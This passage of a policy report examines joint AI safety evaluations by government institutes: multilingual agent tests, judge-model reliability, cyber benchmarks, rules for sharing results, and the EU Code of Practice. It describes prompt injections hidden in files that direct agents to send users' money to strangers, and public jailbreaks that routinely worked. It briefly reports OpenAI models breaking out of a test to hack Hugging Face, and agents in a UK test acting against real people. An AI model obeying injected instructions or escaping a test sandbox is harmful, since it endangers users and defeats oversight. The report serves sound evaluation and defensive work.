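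The tasks came in three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user's request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored or refused the instruction and still did what the user asked. In the third kind, the request was innocent but carrying it out was risky. For example, the agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. It could pass by leaving out the password or asking the user what to do, but not by refusing the whole job.

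The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller, open-weight model passed 14% to 35%, averaging about 23%. In the chatbot exercise, the best rates for particular categories had been close to 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

An agent could fail a test without doing harm. On innocent tasks, it also failed if it couldn't use the tools properly, which happened in about 30% of such tasks in English. Canada found that agents in Farsi often started a harmful task but finished only part of it because they couldn't work the translated tools. On leaks, the smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed the higher score to a weaker ability to follow hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected the models to become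 less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. A single pass rate can't distinguish between refusals, tool failures and completed harmful tasks, so evaluators should report them separately.

The samples were also small. The larger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about 11 points. The real margin may be smaller because both languages used the same tasks, but each task had only one run.

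Translating tools was harder than translating prompts. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent can't find the customer, and the failure looks like a lack of ability. The institutes mostly left the names of tools and variables in English, because programmers in many countries do the same. They translated descriptions and data where that was realistic. For Hindi, the translators also replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. Some of the simulated tools were unconvincing, and in the English tests the agents' output identified the setting as a simulation at least seven times.

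#### Judges of agents

Two judge models scored the agents. Humans also scored them without seeing the judges' verdicts, which was an improvement on the second exercise. The larger judge disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks on average, ranging from 15% to 36% by language. The smaller one, which officially supported only English, disagreed on about 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. The judges had the most trouble with Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent.

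The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were too strict. The direction matters because lenient and strict errors cancel out in the average pass rate. If a judge disagrees with humans on 23% of tasks and three-quarters of those disagreements are lenient, its pass rate will be 11.5 percentage points too high. If half are lenient, the pass rate will be right even though the judge is wrong about almost a quarter of the tasks.

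The judge's reliability also depended on the kind of task. In Farsi, the larger judge disagreed with humans on only 4% of tasks with hidden instructions but on 43.5% of those without. An institute could have used it for tasks with hidden instructions and paid people to score the rest. The original prompt required the judge to identify the kind of task, which the testers already knew, so the French team tried to simplify the judging by writing a version without this step.

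Singapore and South Korea have since continued this work on their own. Their first account, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), appeared in January 2026, and a fuller report (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) followed in June. Each country built its own test system and ran the same 12 everyday scenarios, in areas such as customer support and office work, with no attacker involved. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but looked at information they did not need, which a test that checked only the finished job would have missed. This appears to be the only later joint test between Network members with published results. UK AISI mentions no fourth exercise for the whole Network in its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

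### Agents solving security puzzles

The cyber strand of the July 2025 exercise mainly examined which settings change a score. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly released models, E and F, on 40 professional-level puzzles from Cybench and 79 generally easier ones from Intercode. The baseline was ten attempts at each puzzle, a temperature of 0.7, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

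Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This was surprising for Model E, which had used up its tokens in 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. But more than half of its attempts contained consecutive steps with nearly identical reasoning, so extra tokens mostly let it repeat itself. Model F tended to give up early. The institutes didn't try the higher limit with Model F on Cybench. The result also may not apply to newer models, which can make better use of a large budget. The UK institute warned a year later that cyber tests run on small budgets can understate what a model can do.

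An institute can use this method without repeating the experiment. The researchers recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used, then calculated how many attempts would still have succeeded under lower limits. This let them plot the success rate against the token limit from one set of expensive runs. For these models, the success rate levelled off before 1 million tokens. The calculation can't show what would happen above the highest limit tested, so an evaluator should start with a high limit.

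Model F's results varied between attempts on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, and Model E's varied on 39. With a single attempt, chance would have decided the result on about half the puzzles. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Model E did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F hardly changed, perhaps because other settings already limited the randomness of its word choice. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their list of key findings, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake, but the detailed results consistently show the decline in Model E.

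Some of the failures came from the test itself. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, at least one of them because the test machine couldn't download a file that opened normally in a browser.

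Suppose a model succeeds in 57% of its attempts, and 40% of its failures show a fault. Removing all of those failures would raise the score to 69%. That would be too high, because the faults may not have caused every failure, and some successful attempts ran into them too. It is better to repair the puzzle and rerun it for every model, or remove it for all of them.

### Multilingual research in 2026

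*OmnilingualGAIA2*, a benchmark from Meta, tests newer agents on office-style tasks such as finding emails and changing appointments. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated the tasks into ten languages, ran seven agents three times on each and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Every agent did worse on average outside English.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
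|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

These gaps look similar to the 10–15% gaps in the Network's second exercise, but they measure ability, while the earlier ones measured safeguards. In a country's language, agents can be both worse at useful work and more likely to help a criminal.

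For most agents, extra attempts didn't make up for the loss in performance outside English, and Gemini's gap was slightly smaller on a single attempt, at 7.7 points. Claude, the exception, had a gap of 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 when all three runs had to succeed, so outside English it could often find the solution but did so less reliably. In a separate comparison of four sizes of an older Qwen model, the gap was 8.1 points for the smallest and 12.7 for the largest, so larger models don't necessarily narrow the gap.

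Part of the gap comes from flaws in the test. Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of Claude's gap to the agent, 35% to bad translation and 10% to scoring errors. To find the causes, they had a language model compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same task. Five people then reviewed 140 of the model's findings and agreed with 128. If the 55% share applies to the 14.0-point gap on a single attempt, the agent would account for roughly 8 points.

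The 55% depends on which failures the researchers examined. Translation was the main cause when the agent failed all three runs in the other language, but the agent's own errors were usually the cause when it failed only some of them. If the researchers had examined only the tasks that the agent always solved in English and never in the other language, which are the easiest to spot, they would have attributed most failures to translation. One such task involved events whose English titles began with "Research". Claude solved it in all three English runs but in none in Spanish, where a natural translation can easily put the word for "research" at the end of a title.

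#### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Caciolai and colleagues also measured the reliability of their judge with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If humans accept 79% of the answers, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 79% of the time, but its kappa is 0. In cases where the judge model decided the result, kappa was lowest in Turkish, at 0.89, and was 0.97 in English and Mandarin. Across all English cases, including those where fixed rules decided the result, it was only about 0.72.

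The Network did not publish a kappa for its agent test, but a rough estimate is possible. Humans passed about 35% of the agents' attempts, and the larger judge disagreed with them on 23%. If that judge passed 45%, chance agreement would be 51.5% and kappa about 0.53. The Network's judges had a harder task than Meta's because they had to decide whether an action was harmful, while Meta's judge mostly compared an agent's text with a known correct answer. Meta also tested its judge on translated copies of English transcripts that humans had already labelled. This shows that translation did not impair the judge's grading, but it does not show how the judge would handle an answer an agent originally wrote in Hindi.

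#### Industry advice on dangerous subjects

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers the tests that are hardest to share, those for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends having native speakers write the tests from scratch and checking the judge model separately in each language. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a weakness could lie in either the model or the filters around it.

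Attackers can mix two languages in a sentence, write Hindi in Latin letters, or hide an instruction in a foreign-language document that an agent will read. None of the three joint exercises tested these methods systematically. A country could do so fairly cheaply with the help of people who already mix languages or transliterate when they write to friends.

The forum suggests three levels of coverage, since nobody can thoroughly test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A few priority languages would get full tests, others a basic set, and the rest a minimum check. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than other tests, because an attacker can use any language where the safeguards are weak, including one that few ordinary users speak. A government might therefore have a reason to pay for tests in a language that hardly anyone in its country speaks.

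Translation also creates two security problems. If a model saw the English version of a benchmark in training, the translated version may be contaminated too. And a question about weapons can leak from any translator, annotation company or online translation service that handles it. The Canadian team used Microsoft's translator for prompts about fraud and privacy, which seems reasonable, but an institute shouldn't do the same with a question about growing a pathogen. That question needs a translator with the right clearance who knows both the language and the biology, and many countries may have no such person.

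### How to run a joint test

The three exercises and the later research suggest the following procedure for two or more institutes.

1. **Fix the settings in writing.** The institutes agree on the model version, host, prompts, token limit, sampling settings and the rule for extracting answers. They first try a few settings on a handful of tasks, because a temperature that suits one model may harm another.

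2. **Compare a small sample by hand.** Every institute runs the same 20 questions and exchanges the full answers. If one gets 19 right and another 17, they look at the questions on which they differ before running anything else. A fault like the one in the pilot, which cost Singapore 6.3 points, would affect about one question in 20, so a second sample is worthwhile if the first shows no differences.

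3. **Check that every task is possible.** Someone completes each task from inside the test environment, using only the tools the agent will have. For translated tasks, this has to happen in each language.

4. **Adapt the prompts to the culture.** Native speakers change names, companies, laws and payment services, and remove requests that would be harmless in their country. The more they change, the less comparable the languages become. One solution is to keep a common set with close translations for comparing languages, and add a local set that native speakers write themselves. The institutes report the two separately.

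5. **Have native speakers check the judge.** They label answers without seeing its verdicts, and two people label some of the same answers so that the institutes know how often humans disagree. If the judge is wrong about 20% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 points takes about 250 labelled answers per language. The July 2025 exercise had about 310, from 156 tasks and two agents. The institutes calculate kappa and the direction of the errors for each language and kind of task, and leave the scoring to humans where the judge does badly.

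6. **Repeat the runs.** Five runs per task are a sensible starting point for agents, judging by the cyber strand. If the budget won't cover five runs in every language, the institutes can repeat a random sample of tasks in each and use it to estimate how much the scores vary.

7. **Report the kinds of failure separately.** For each language, the report gives the share of tasks in which the agent refused, did harm, or failed for technical reasons. The institutes also read a sample of the tasks that an agent passed in English and failed in another language, and publish how many of those failures came from translation or scoring. Without that step, a ministry might demand better safeguards from a developer when the real problem was a badly translated tool.

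## Deciding what evaluation results and methods to share

The American, British and Singaporean teams found the fault in their 2024 pilot by reading each other's code and transcripts. Little of this material was sensitive, because they had tested a model that anyone can download on public questions. According to NIST, members thought two of the benchmarks were probably saturated but used them anyway, since the aim was to learn how to run a test together. An institute that tests whether an unreleased model can hack a bank holds far more sensitive files.

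### Why institutes hold things back

A dangerous-capability test includes instructions for bringing out that capability. Testers have to find the right prompts, tools and settings to get a model to write working attack code, and an attacker who obtained these could skip that work. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that even leaked results could help a rival by pointing to promising lines of research. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because the questions may end up in training data.

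Most institutes also depend on developers' consent. If an institute lets a company's secrets leak, the company can refuse to hand over its next model. An institute without legal powers can't force the company to share it, and may not know what to ask for.

Each extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each institute had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with ten. This helps explain why governments prefer to share their most sensitive material with one or two allies.

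Sharing has benefits too. Thurnherr argues that common standards spare companies from meeting different demands in each country and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Institutes also spend less time repeating each other's work. At their first meeting in 2024, the Network's members agreed to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate", which left almost all the details undecided. What to share was still an open question in February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

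### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr wrote a framework for the UK and US institutes, which had the best access to developers. If an item seems useful to share, the institute would check whether it includes sensitive or proprietary information, such as a company's trade secrets, and whether a leak could advance research into AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

If both answers are no, the institute shares the item with the whole Network by default. If either is yes, the institute withholds the item from the Network for now but might still share it with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

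| Tier | Rule | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Share by default | Lessons from building an institute, and its research plans; evaluation standards; risk management standards; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Decide case by case | Preliminary research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; pre-deployment results, once the model is out; results of tests run after release |
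| "High trust" | Keep from the Network by default | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; pre-deployment results before release; access to unreleased models; weights, private datasets and other company secrets |

Timing and detail can move an item between tiers. Pre-deployment results drop from "high trust" to "gray area" when the model comes out, because a leak would then harm the developer less. Thurnherr also suggests that an institute could share a less detailed version of an incident report.

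The framework's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how badly the recipient needs the information. Suppose the UK institute finds that an unreleased model can break into software that Kenyan hospitals use. On a strict reading of the framework, the UK institute shouldn't tell the Kenyan institute until after release, although the hospitals need the time before release to prepare. A short warning that left out the technique and the model's name would probably carry little risk.

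The two questions also don't cover contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. A set of unpublished maths questions is neither a company secret nor a security risk, so the institute would share it by default, even though every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and will need frequent revision. If the institutes gained legal power to demand information, for example, they would have less reason to worry about upsetting companies.

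### What governments have shared since

Governments have shared most of the first tier, often publicly. NAAIMES published its best-practice document, and the UK and Singapore release their testing software for free. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the security changes the institute made after a failure in which agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. Governments may have made less progress on sharing incident definitions, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still lists common fields for incident reports among its proposals for cooperation.

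The "gray area" results that governments have published mostly cover models that were already public, though the US centre has stopped publishing them. UK AISI reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments can use this lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a similar ability, while attackers learn very little from it. The Network published detailed methods from its third joint exercise but withheld the names of the models.

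Governments have mostly kept "high trust" information out of the Network, as Thurnherr advised. The US government may soon hold more of this information, because President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Thurnherr assumed the UK and the US would decide together what to share with everyone else, but in September 2026 the White House grouped the UK with the recipients.

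### The Canadian institute's rules

In July 2026 the Canadian institute proposed an answer to the Network's open question. ISED recommends selective disclosure, which means sharing as much as possible by default and withholding specific details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. It asks evaluators to disclose at least the following:

- The intent of the test, including the kind of use it represents. A test in which an ordinary user asks once says little about a criminal who rephrases a request hundreds of times.
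- The method, including how the evaluator calculated the score, what instructions the judge model or human graders had, and how far humans checked the automatic scores.
- The exact model and its settings, such as the version, temperature and system prompt.
- The limits of the result, including confidence intervals, saturation and known scoring errors.
- Any conflict of interest, especially a relationship with the developer.

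Evaluators should withhold datasets with dangerous content (such as questions and answers about making weapons), what they learn from attacking a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. Instead of releasing a dangerous dataset, they can explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps add some made-up examples.

How much evaluators withhold depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted recipients, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

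ISED also advises evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from the details they publish. If evaluators reported that a jailbreak worked only in Telugu, and only when the user spread the request over several messages, they would give an attacker most of the method.

These rules cover contamination, which Thurnherr's questions don't, and they allow more sharing with the Network. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods, while ISED names the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive jailbreak methods. However, ISED doesn't say whether trusted bodies should get results before or after a model's release, or what to do if the developer objects. It also treats trusted bodies as one group, although a government may trust some members of the Network much more than others.

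### How much of a test set to keep private

Evaluators are still debating how much of a benchmark to keep private, according to ISED. If an institute publishes all its questions, outsiders can find mistakes in the answer key, but developers can train their models on the questions. If it publishes none, the questions stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust that the questions are good.

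Some simple statistics can narrow the choice. Suppose an institute has 400 questions, divides them at random and tests a model that gets about 80% right. The private questions give an uncontaminated score, and the gap between the public and private scores can reveal contamination. The margin on that gap is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/public + 1/private))

where "public" and "private" are the numbers of questions in each part.

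| Questions kept private | Margin on the private score | Margin on the gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (10%) | 12 points | 13 points |
| 200 (50%) | 6 points | 8 points |
| 300 (75%) | 5 points | 9 points |
| 360 (90%) | 4 points | 13 points |

An even split is best for detecting contamination. Keeping 75% private is only one point worse and gives developers half as many questions to copy. With 90% private, the institute could detect only a large gap, and outsiders would have 40 questions to check. So keeping about three-quarters private seems a sensible starting point for a benchmark of this size, though an institute with many more questions could withhold a larger share.

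Testing a closed model reveals the private questions to its developer, so the institute could write some new questions every year and publish the oldest. Publishing them would also let outsiders check the quality of its past tests.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI. They planned at least one joint exercise on "a publicly accessible model", according to the agreement as quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That autumn they went further, testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and giving Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October. They published a report on 19 November.

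MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run separate tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that they worked together on methods and interpreting the results. The table combines figures from their report with the summary in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The figures in brackets are for the best of the other models each institute tested.

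| Area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | On a public benchmark, mostly well below human experts | Not published |
| Cyber | Solved 32.5% of 40 public puzzles (35%) | Solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level tasks (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Achieved 57% of the best human improvement to machine-learning models (48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
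| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

The cyber results show why it helps to see both countries' tests. In the American test, the new model did slightly worse than the best of the others, solving 13 of 40 puzzles (32.5%) rather than 14 (35%). In the British test, it did slightly better, completing five of 14 tasks (36%) rather than four (29%). Each difference was a single puzzle or task, so neither is evidence that one model was better.

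The UK institute also used the exercise to check for contamination. Its full set of 47 cyber tasks included 15 public and 32 private ones. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, which would be expected if it had seen the public ones in training. But with so few tasks, the gap would have to be nearly 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The two sets also covered different kinds of task.

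After the model's release, the two institutes made opposite decisions about whether to publish their pre-deployment biology results. The US institute published its score, which revealed little because the benchmark was already public. The UK institute withheld its findings from the public but may have shared them privately with the Americans. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the institutes carried out another joint pre-deployment test that December, on OpenAI's o1.

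### Two-country arrangements in 2026

Relations between the two institutes are now less certain. The *Memorandum of Understanding* that the US and British governments signed in September 2025 says they will work on best practice in measurement, try to understand the most advanced models better and exchange staff. It doesn't mention the joint tests or shared model access in the 2024 agreement, though it leaves existing agreements in place.

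The memorandum isn't legally binding, and it takes effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reported in late October that the memorandum had been only partly revived, with talks stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. At least on paper, these disputes are holding up cooperation on AI measurement.

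In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute their new models until the US had tested them. The request briefly put the institute's early access in doubt. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

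The UK institute gets models from the companies, so it doesn't need the American institute to pass them on. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for example, describes partnerships with both institutes. When a company has agreements with both, the institutes can test the same model without exchanging its secrets, which makes a leak less likely. But this doesn't protect the UK if the American government makes a request to the company.

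The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. They will regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so Kenya, Singapore and the others would need different arrangements to receive the same material.

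A country outside the alliance can still do useful work with a partner. Singapore and South Korea tested for data leaks using everyday office tasks, so they didn't need an intelligence channel. Sharing more sensitive information requires secure systems on both sides. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives as examples a dataset of models' dangerous answers and the date a company plans to start training a new model.

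### Sorting the results of an invented cyber evaluation

Suppose an institute has tested an unreleased model, with the developer's agreement, on 60 cyber tasks, 45 that it wrote itself and 15 from a public benchmark. The model solved 12 tasks (20%) with a simple agent and 27 (45%) with a better scaffold. Staff also found a jailbreak that works nine times out of ten. The institute now has six items and must decide how to share each one.

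| Item | Who gets it in full | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both success rates, with the method, settings and margins | The developer now, the public after release | An attacker learns little from a percentage, but before release it is commercially sensitive |
| A program that finds broken tasks in the logs | The public | It contains nothing secret or dangerous, and other institutes can use it |
| The 45 unpublished tasks, with solutions | Trusted bodies that will run them | The solutions are attack instructions, and a developer could train on them |
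| The better scaffold | The developer and trusted bodies | They need it to repeat the result, and an attacker could use it to get the same improvement |
| The jailbreak | The developer at once, trusted bodies once it is fixed | The developer has to fix it, and until then anyone could copy it |
| How the developer's misuse filter works | Nobody else | The institute learned this in confidence, and a leak could help attackers and end its access |

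The institute would send the jailbreak to trusted bodies sooner if it also worked on models that were already public, because other governments would then need to know about it.

The public report should describe what the institute has withheld. For the private tasks, it can state how many there are, what skills they require and how long they take a human expert. It should give both success rates and describe the scaffold in general terms. If it gave only the 45%, an outsider who tried a simple agent and got about 20% might conclude that the institute had made a mistake.

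The developer might ask the institute to leave out the 45% figure because ordinary users won't have the scaffold. The institute should refuse, since a capable attacker could build one. Refusing will be much easier if the access agreement already gives the institute the final say over how it presents the results.

The agreement should also allow urgent warnings before release. If the model can break into software that controls power stations, the institute must be able to warn its own energy ministry and partner governments without describing the technique. If the model finds an unknown flaw in that software, the institute also has to tell the software's maker, which isn't one of ISED's three audiences.

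## Using shared methods in national rules

A government that gets a good test method from abroad can give it to its own testers as advice or require developers to use it. Methods usually become compulsory in stages. Experts agree on a principle, an agency turns it into voluntary guidance, a code or standard makes it specific enough to check, and a law penalises companies that ignore it.

One shared principle is that a test score needs a margin of error. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that the Network's members called uncertainty estimates critical. The US draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, helps evaluators apply this principle. The EU's Code of Practice lists adequate samples and checks of statistical significance among the ways a developer can show that its evaluation is sound. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the European Commission can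 now fine those that don't.

The EU published its Code in July 2025, six months before the US draft and seven months before the Network announced its points of agreement. The Act's duties took effect that August, so the EU could not wait for ten governments to agree.

### What the Network agreed, and what it left open

The Network's members agree on eight points:

1. Evaluators should set a clear objective before they design or run a test.
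2. They should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should decide whether they want the model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and set up the test accordingly.
4. They should check quality both when designing the test and when reading the results.
5. They should report each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's capabilities.
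6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Evaluators should make their results robust and relevant outside the test, for example by using realistic tools and budgets.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

Governments with very different politics could accept this list partly because it sets no thresholds and names no dangers. This lack of detail also makes it hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company ran a test five times but not whether it "considered" other cultures enough.

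The members also listed five open questions. By July, according to UK AISI, the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had published answers to three of them: what to prioritise, what to share and how to test whole systems. The other two, including how flexible a report template should be, matter a lot to regulators. Without a common template, one laboratory might count refusals as failures while another leaves them out, and a regulator comparing their scores might not notice.

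The other question is whether evaluations should start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that many useful tests, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. The EU has already chosen to start from risk models, since its Code builds evaluations around scenarios in which a model causes a particular kind of harm.

### Britain's voluntary approach

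The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is a plan for the stage between guidance and standards. It followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. It wants to develop new practices with industry that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not trying to make the practices compulsory.

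A voluntary practice is easy to revise when models change, and developers may be more candid with an institute that can't fine them, but they can also stop cooperating. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warns that its access depends on the companies' goodwill. The day after that paper was published, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no legal powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

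| Stage | Document | Consequence for a developer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical consensus | The Network's eight points | None |
| Voluntary guidance | NIST AI 800-2 | None |
| Best practice that may inform standards | The UK institute's plan | None |
| Code | EU Code of Practice | It must show in another way that it complies with the Act |
| Legal duty | EU AI Act | Orders, restrictions or fines |

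### What the EU's Code requires of an evaluation

The Code's safety chapter covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. In a statement included with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had about 5 to 15 developers in mind. They warned that the Act's threshold, a training run of more than 10²⁵ calculations, could soon cover hundreds of models. Signing is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a developer may prove compliance by other appropriate methods.

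Appendix 3 requires the evaluations in a full risk assessment to have three qualities. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks.

- **Internal validity** means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. If a third of the tasks are broken, the 20% is wrong even as a score on that test. Developers can demonstrate internal validity with large enough samples, repeated runs, inspection of transcripts and human graders who don't know which model they are grading.
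- **External validity** can be poor even if the score itself is accurate. If the simulated networks have no defenders, 20% may be a poor guide to attacks on a bank. The developer can document such differences.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The developer can have an independent group repeat the test, or securely give the material to the EU's AI Office.

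Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same three qualities for EU evaluations, along with a fourth, portability, when no standards for such evaluations existed. The Code doesn't require portability, although a country that wanted to rerun a developer's test would probably find it useful.

Appendix 3 also sets a minimum for capability elicitation. Evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the tools the model is likely to have in ordinary use.

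The people running the tests need relevant expertise, which they can show with a doctorate, a well-known evaluation method they developed, or three years of experience. A new institute could train its own staff until they have the three years of experience.

Developers must also appoint independent outside evaluators, and may not store or analyse those evaluators' questions and answers without permission. The duty to appoint evaluators has two exceptions, one of which applies when a developer has searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators worldwide, developers could end up using this exception often.

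The other covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. Among other conditions, its benchmark scores must be no higher, within a negligible margin. This is sensible for a minor update, but a small benchmark can't show that the new model is no more capable. If two models each answer 160 of 200 questions correctly, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 8 percentage points, so the new one could still be noticeably more capable. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for such errors but doesn't give a figure.

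Two provisions determine how easily the Network's work could affect these duties. The Code loosely defines "best practice" as whatever developers of such models accept as the best methods at the time, so the Network's guidance would count only if the companies adopted it. But signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics, so governments could influence the duties more directly by getting a method into a formal standard. They could also propose the method when the Commission revises the Code. The lead drafters wanted the Commission to consider a revision about every two years.

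### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists four main powers:

| Article of the Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain the access needed to do so |
| 93 | Order corrective measures, which can include taking a model off the market |
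| 101 | Impose fines |

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). No other member of the Network is known to have such a strong legal right to access frontier models.

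A shortage of staff may limit the office more than the law does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began. The Code's lead drafters had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and a team of five spends 20 business days testing each model for each of the Code's four main risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation). That would take 12,000 working days a year. Thirty-six people doing nothing else could supply about 7,900. The office will have to test a few models itself and judge the rest largely from developers' reports.

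It can also learn from complaints, for which Gao describes separate channels for the public, companies that build on a model and whistleblowers. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved.

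The EU's powers over frontier models took effect before some of its rules on how those models are used. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed requirements for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028.

### When a country can rely on someone else's test

A country without a laboratory can use a foreign result safely if it meets five conditions:

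- **The same model version.** Developers often update a model without changing its name, and a local supplier may compress or retrain it.
- **The same safeguards.** The test should use the safeguards that the country's users or attackers will face.
- **A relevant language and use.** The test should resemble what people in the country will do with the model, or what attackers might do to them.
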